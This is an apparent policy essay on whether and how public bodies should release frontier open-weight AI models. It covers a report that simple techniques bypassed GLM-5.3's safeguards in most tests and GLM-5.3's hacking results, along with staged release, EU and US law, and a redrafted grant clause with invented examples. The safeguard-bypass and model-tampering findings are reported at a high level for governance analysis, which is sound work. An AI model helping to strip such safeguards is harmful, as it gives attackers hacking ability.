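On September 29, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests. The report concluded that these weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to criminals, and that defenders can benefit from it too. According to 证券时报, GLM-5.3 completed a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, which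 Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, did so in 56. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown browser flaws, and confirmed in an isolated environment that an attack using them would work.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells hosted access, so it gains if people distrust open weights. Fasano and colleagues also report that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June with a different method. The finding about GLM-5.3's abilities is better supported, because CAISI and the Japanese institute reached similar conclusions.

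Z.ai does not seem to have answered the report directly. 证券时报 covered the report the next day, pointing out that GLM-5.3 did have safety mechanisms and repeating the company's August account of them. That account doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, since Z.ai had already said that two of the three safety layers would stop working after release.

The predicted attacks have not clearly happened. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that by October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

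### What the two weeks achieved

The delay gave the partners some time with the model and gave other Chinese developers an example to follow. But it was very short compared with the head start that some defenders already had. Two more weeks adds only about 7% to the lag behind closed models that Barry measured for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Before GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software through Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Reuters describes the project as a consortium of Western companies. A software company elsewhere would benefit when the partners repaired programs it also used, but it could not use Mythos Preview to examine its own software. For such a company, the two weeks and the public weights may have mattered more than the 7%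 figure suggests.

The early stages were also a poor test of the eventual release, because partners and subscribers used the model on Z.ai's machines, and ordinary subscribers had all three layers around it. A downloaded copy has one layer, which people can easily get past, so a month of safe use on the service would be weak evidence that the copy is safe. The "trusted access" programme let Z.ai check who used the sensitive functions on its own service, but the outside tests suggest that the public weights had much of the same ability, and no one verifies the people who download them.

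Z.ai announced an approximate release date before it had finished its assessments. Tse and colleagues say it published the weights only after the assessments were complete, but they don't say what result would have kept the weights private, or what had made the model acceptable by the time of release.

A public body could follow Z.ai's release order with three changes. It could have outsiders attack the bare weights while the hosted service is running, let an institute such as CAISI publish its findings before the weights are released instead of weeks afterwards, and decide in advance which findings would stop that release. This would probably take months, and the body would have to accept the delay or admit that its early stages mainly prepare customers.

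A developer that carefully stages the release of a new version may already have released much of what someone would need to build that version. GLM-5.3, for example, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. A well-funded group could in principle have done similar training on the public weights of GLM-5.2.

### After the weights are public

A model can turn out to be more dangerous than its builder thought. Tse and colleagues say that if a released model moves into the red zone, everyone around it has to respond.

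Helping defenders is probably the most useful response. Z.ai announced an "Open Source Shield" to check selected open-source projects for flaws, give their developers access to the model for defensive work and add code checking to its programming software. The company says 100 security firms had connected GLM models to their products and work by mid-September. Security was also Z.ai's first specialised market to bring in large-scale revenue, so the figure is better evidence of commercial demand than of how many flaws were repaired. A public body would do more good by paying for repairs in places that can't buy security products, such as small hospitals and volunteer software projects.

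Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can also ask for identification before a download. Few people own machines that can run a model with 753 billion weights, like GLM-5.3, so many of its users rely on companies that run it for them, and those companies can apply filters. Hosting platforms can scan files for hidden threats. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Protect AI's Guardian, which works with Hugging Face, has found security problems in thousands of open models. These scans protect people from sabotaged copies, but they don't prevent people from misusing the models.

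Restrictions on use tend to disappear as copies of a model spread. Tse and colleagues note that people who modify a model and upload it again don't reliably carry over the original's restrictions. Contracts don't solve this. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

Some modified copies can be tracked. Soon after GLM-5.3's release, its Hugging Face page listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Researchers can also compare a model's weights with those of known models to infer which one it came from. Before release, they can hide a mark in the weights that survives some changes. These methods help builders warn people using a faulty version and help investigators trace the origin of a criminal's model. But a determined person can remove the marks, and a copy that never leaves a private machine won't appear on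 any list.

Abuse of hosted models can give some indirect evidence of how people misuse downloaded ones. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for it on comparable hosted models, since people are probably trying similar things with both. A public body that keeps running its own hosted service after releasing the weights would have this evidence. If it saw a sudden rise in requests for attacks on hospital software, it could warn hospitals even though it couldn't see how people were using the private copies.

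A corrected version helps only if people install it. Ordinary users are more likely to switch if the new version is also better at the tasks they use it for. A voluntary mailing list for security notices would reach many of the organisations that run the model. If the improvements also make the new version more dangerous, the builder has to test it again and reconsider who should get it first.

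## Writing the commitment and its exceptions

A public body usually has to write its rules on testing and release into a law or a grant agreement before anyone has trained the model. It can promise to release the weights whatever happens, promise to release them unless a reviewer finds a specified danger, or promise nothing and decide about each model once it exists.

### Three forms of commitment

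An unconditional promise gives contributors the most certainty. A library that donates its Estonian newspapers knows it will be able to download the resulting model, even if the government changes. Microsoft (2026), in the July open letter, credits open-source software with creating a shared foundation of knowledge for generations of engineers. People build more readily on software that nobody can withdraw. An unconditional promise suits a small translation model, whose abilities the builder can predict. It does not suit a model that might turn out to be dangerous, because the builder would have to break the promise to withhold it.

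Release by default keeps most of that certainty. The builder publishes the weights unless someone shows that the model meets a narrow exception, so a vague worry isn't enough to stop release.

Deciding case by case whether to release the weights lets the builder use everything it knows at the time, including what rivals have published. This approach suits a model for designing proteins, where the useful and the dangerous abilities may be the same. But contributors can't know in advance whether the weights will be released, and the weights stay private whenever the committee can't agree.

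The choice between release by default and case-by-case review depends largely on how many of the models are likely to be dangerous. In an invented example, a government funds 20 models. Under release by default, the reviewer misses 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly withholds 5% of the safe ones. Under case-by-case review, a more cautious committee misses 5% of the dangerous models but withholds half of the safe ones.

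| Dangerous models among the 20 | Form | Dangerous models released, on average | Safe models withheld, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release by default | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Case by case | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| 10 | Release by default | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | Case by case | 0.5 | 5 |

With one dangerous model, the committee prevents 0.15 dangerous releases but withholds 8.55 more safe models. The committee is therefore worthwhile only if a dangerous release does at least 57 times as much harm as withholding a safe model. With ten dangerous models, that threshold falls to three times as much harm. A programme that builds small language models should therefore release by default, while one that aims for the frontier has a better case for deciding model by model.

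### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to a public body that develops a general-purpose model and gives it away, just as it does to a company. The Act lets developers of open-source models skip two sets of documents, one for regulators and one for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A non-commercial licence, which the Large AI Grand Challenge allowed, doesn't qualify under the Commission's guidelines. Developers who qualify still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data.

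This relief ends if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. It must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the serious risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before release. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that wouldn't remove copies on other people's machines.

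*Beyond the Binary* notes that a voluntary Code of Practice acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages safeguards and clear documentation beforehand. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree not to release a model until they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A public builder could cite that agreement as a reason to withhold a model, but the builder itself would decide whether the risks were acceptable.

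The EU amended the Act this summer through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which was published on July 24 and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the regulation delays the rules for many high-risk systems, prohibits additional uses, makes it easier to process personal data to detect bias, and expands the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the main changes concern deadlines and supervision. The treatment of open-source models therefore seems unchanged.

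A grant agreement can't excuse a breach of the Act. But the Act largely lets developers choose how they reduce risk, so a developer that has promised its funder open weights could argue that filtering the training data was enough. A funder can prevent that argument by specifying in the grant agreement when the developer must withhold the weights.

### What US law requires

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three policies on open weights in a report for President Biden. The government could restrict the release of powerful models, monitor them, or accept and promote openness.

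NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out arguments about restricting weights, promoting openness, and monitoring. Restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop, but they would also slow safety research and achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models. They could also miss serious harms, since people were making sexual images of children with models well below 10 billion weights, the report's threshold for a powerful model. Some commenters also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects the publication of weights. Promoting openness would help small companies and academic researchers but leave the government less able to understand the risks. Monitoring would allow time to hire experts and develop tests, though NTIA warned that poor monitoring could use up public money without reducing the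 risk much.

NTIA recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions for the time being. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which ended the reporting duties for developers of advanced models. Some monitoring continues. The government's testing centre, CAISI, has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, but it has no power to delay a release.

Current federal policy rests on an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to be covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a mandatory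 licence for releasing a model.

The framework that followed in August covers only closed models. According to Axios, it also provides that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited reports that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. Even if those models were included, developers could decline to take part.

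On September 29, the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Several of the companies, including Meta and Nvidia, publish open-weight models. A public body could copy the accord's structure, since a project's managers would find it harder to ignore an auditor who reports to an independent committee.

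State law goes further. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and treats open and closed models alike. It requires developers to disclose how they manage risk but not to get permission. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a university consortium would be exempt from them however capable its model was.

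Congress may replace these state laws. A House draft would override them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither appears to have become law. Meanwhile, industry is lobbying for open weights, with the Business Software Alliance citing lower AI costs across many sectors (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

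Neither EU nor US law currently specifies which test results should lead a public body to withhold a model's weights, so the body has to write that rule itself.

### The habit of secrecy and the pressure to pass

Advocates of open weights worry that officials will use an exception for dangerous models to withhold ones that are merely embarrassing or commercially valuable. Even honest officials may be too cautious, because they get blamed for misuse but not for the research that withholding a model prevents.

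The American framework shows how secrecy can spread. The June order classified the government's hacking tests, which is reasonable because they could help attackers. The White House then chose not to publish the framework either, although the order did not require this. Companies not invited to the August briefing didn't know what the framework contained. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers were largely left out, and a coalition from the left and right called for publication. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly choosing who gets a head start. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could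 share those models with foreign governments.

Critics of open-weights commitments have the opposite worry. Once a minister has announced a release date, the builder has a strong reason to pass the tests, and it can do so without making the model any safer. It can hire a lenient tester, tamper with the model half-heartedly or keep repeating the test. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each time by luck, the chance that it passes at least one of three independent tests is

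*1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%*

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to American open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, so a developer that failed the safety criteria could lose its entire payment. This adds to the pressure on developers and might lead them to filter their training data from the beginning or to look for an easier test. The proposal is much safer if someone other than the developer does the testing.

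### A redrafted clause

The capstone proposal is for a model that is permanently open and at or near the frontier. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge has a similar aim, and the European Commission expects it to deliver open models for public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. A funder with that aim could write the following terms.

1. The builder will publish each model's weights, code and documentation within 120 days of finishing it, under an irrevocable licence open to anyone, unless the reviewer finds that the model meets the trigger. No release takes place before the reviewer has finished its tests.
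2. A model meets the trigger if, after tampering, it gives people substantially more help than any open-weight model they can already download with making a weapon capable of mass casualties or with breaking into computer systems. The funder publishes an annex before training starts that defines "substantially" and explains how to treat uncertain results.
3. The reviewer is an institute that neither the builder nor the funding ministry controls. It receives the complete model at least 90 days before the release date, does the tampering itself and reports every test it runs. The builder and the reviewer get the same payment whatever the result.
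4. Within 30 days of a decision to withhold the weights, the reviewer publishes its reasons, the scores, the models it used for comparison and any dissenting opinion. It may keep back only details that would help an attacker.
5. The reviewer reconsiders every six months. If it misses the deadline on a hacking finding, the builder releases the weights. If it misses the deadline on a weapons finding, the weights stay private and a second institute, named in the annex, takes over the review.
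6. While the weights are private, the funder pays for a hosted service that everyone can use on equal terms. Auditors appointed by parliament can examine and alter the model's internals on the builder's machines. Two public computing centres in other countries hold copies in case the builder closes.
7. The funder will pay to keep every released model available for ten years. It will also fund successors that aim for the frontier, and each of them goes through the same review.

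The last term separates two promises that the original phrase combines. Under this term, people keep a released model permanently, but nobody promises in advance to release a successor whose abilities are unknown.

The trigger names abilities and leaves out size and reputation, so a ministry can't use it to hide a model that criticises the government. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks that a rule based on capability is easier to justify in law than one based on openness, and that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone (*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026). NTIA's example of sexual images shows that any fixed list can miss harms, so a funder of image generators would need to add that one to the trigger.

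The two deadlines differ because a hacking model becomes less dangerous as defenders fix flaws, while instructions for a weapon may stay just as dangerous. A missed deadline is therefore a poor reason to publish such instructions.

Equal payment protects the tests but weakens Hedlin's incentive, since the builder earns as much from a dangerous model as from a safe one. A funder could restore some of the incentive by giving builders with a record of safe releases priority for the next grant. Builders would then have more reason to lobby the reviewer, which is another reason to appoint the reviewer independently.

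Because the trigger compares each model with the latest open-weight ones, danger could still build up over several releases. The annex should set a second limit on the total increase in danger since the date of the grant, and require a new public decision when a model reaches it.

### Two invented models

Suppose the annex sets the hacking threshold at ten percentage points above the best open-weight model, and the weapons threshold at a 1.5-fold increase in people's success compared with that model, using the upper end of the estimated range.

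The builder finishes a model called Wren, which is well behind the best open-weight models. Once tampered with, Wren completes 22% of the hacking tasks, while the best open-weight model completes 50%. Wren gives no more help with weapons than models people can already download. The reviewer reports after six weeks, and the builder publishes the weights the next day. Under an unconditional promise, the public would have had the weights six weeks earlier and avoided the cost of the review.

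Two years later the builder finishes Osprey, which completes 68% of the tasks while the best open-weight model still completes 50%. The reviewer withholds the weights and publishes the 18-point gap. Schools and newspapers use Osprey through the hosted service, and the auditors study it without filters. A small clinic that can't send its records elsewhere has to keep using Wren.

Six months later a company publishes an open-weight model that completes 61% of the tasks. Osprey is now only seven points ahead, so the reviewer clears it for release. If no company had published such a model, the gap would have stayed at 18 points and Osprey could have remained private for years. The clause does not settle the conflict over models that have no open equivalent, but it gives advocates of release a specific number they can dispute on a set date.

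A weapons result would be harder to settle. Suppose the reviewer's best estimate is that Osprey makes success 1.2 times as likely, with a range from 0.8 to 1.9. The true effect is probably small, but the top of the range is above 1.5, so the weights stay private. The builder could pay for a larger trial to narrow the range, or train a version without the hazardous biology and submit that.

The hosted service is the part most likely to fail. A later government could stop paying for it, leaving the public with neither the weights nor the service. At the earlier estimate of $10.6 million a year for a million users, three years of computing would cost about $32 million. The funder should set that money aside when it signs the grant.

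### Who may decide

One country's institutions would run this process, but the model could affect people everywhere. Voters in the funding country pay for the model and can vote out the government that releases it. People abroad have no such vote, even though a hospital there may have to deal with an attack that uses the model, and a university may depend on it for research.

National accountability can lead to too much openness or too little. The table applies the formula for choosing between release and hosting to two invented models, with amounts in millions of euros. "Harm" is the expected harm that hosting would prevent.

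| Invented model | Benefit of openness at home | Harm at home | Benefit abroad | Harm abroad | Result counting only home | Result counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking model from a well-defended country | 30 | 10 | 60 | 150 | Release (+20) | Host (−70) |
| Research model from a poorly defended country | 30 | 40 | 400 | 150 | Host (−10) | Release (+240) |

The funder can correct part of this by telling the reviewer to give a benefit or harm the same weight wherever it occurs. People in other countries would still have no power over the decision, and the reviewer may know little about hospitals in Malawi or laboratories in Peru. Seats for foreign experts would help, as would a period in which anyone affected can submit evidence. Those who submitted evidence could then check the published reasons to see whether the reviewer had used it.

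Giving every affected country a veto would go too far, because one objection could keep a useful model from everyone else. Giving a veto only to a few powerful countries would be worse in one respect, because some of them already control the strongest closed models. The argument for letting outsiders delay a release is stronger than the argument for letting them force one, because no one can undo a release. But a delay harms people who were counting on the model, so it should have a time limit and require evidence of a specific danger.

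No international body has the authority to settle such disputes. *Beyond the Binary* found no consensus among governments on open-weight models. The declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the particular risks of advanced models. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

Export controls are a poor substitute for an agreement. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Mishcon de Reya considers computing power the only realistic place to enforce them, since chips are scarce and traceable while anyone can copy a file. Controlling chips also lets the countries that make them decide for everyone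 else.

Hedlin thinks the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had frontier open-weight models, because each would be giving up something comparable. If only China had such models, an American proposal could look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. The same reasoning suggests that a European public model near the frontier would strengthen Europe's position in such talks. Europe would not have to release the weights first, and an offer to withhold them under shared rules would be worth more before release, when Europe could still withhold them.
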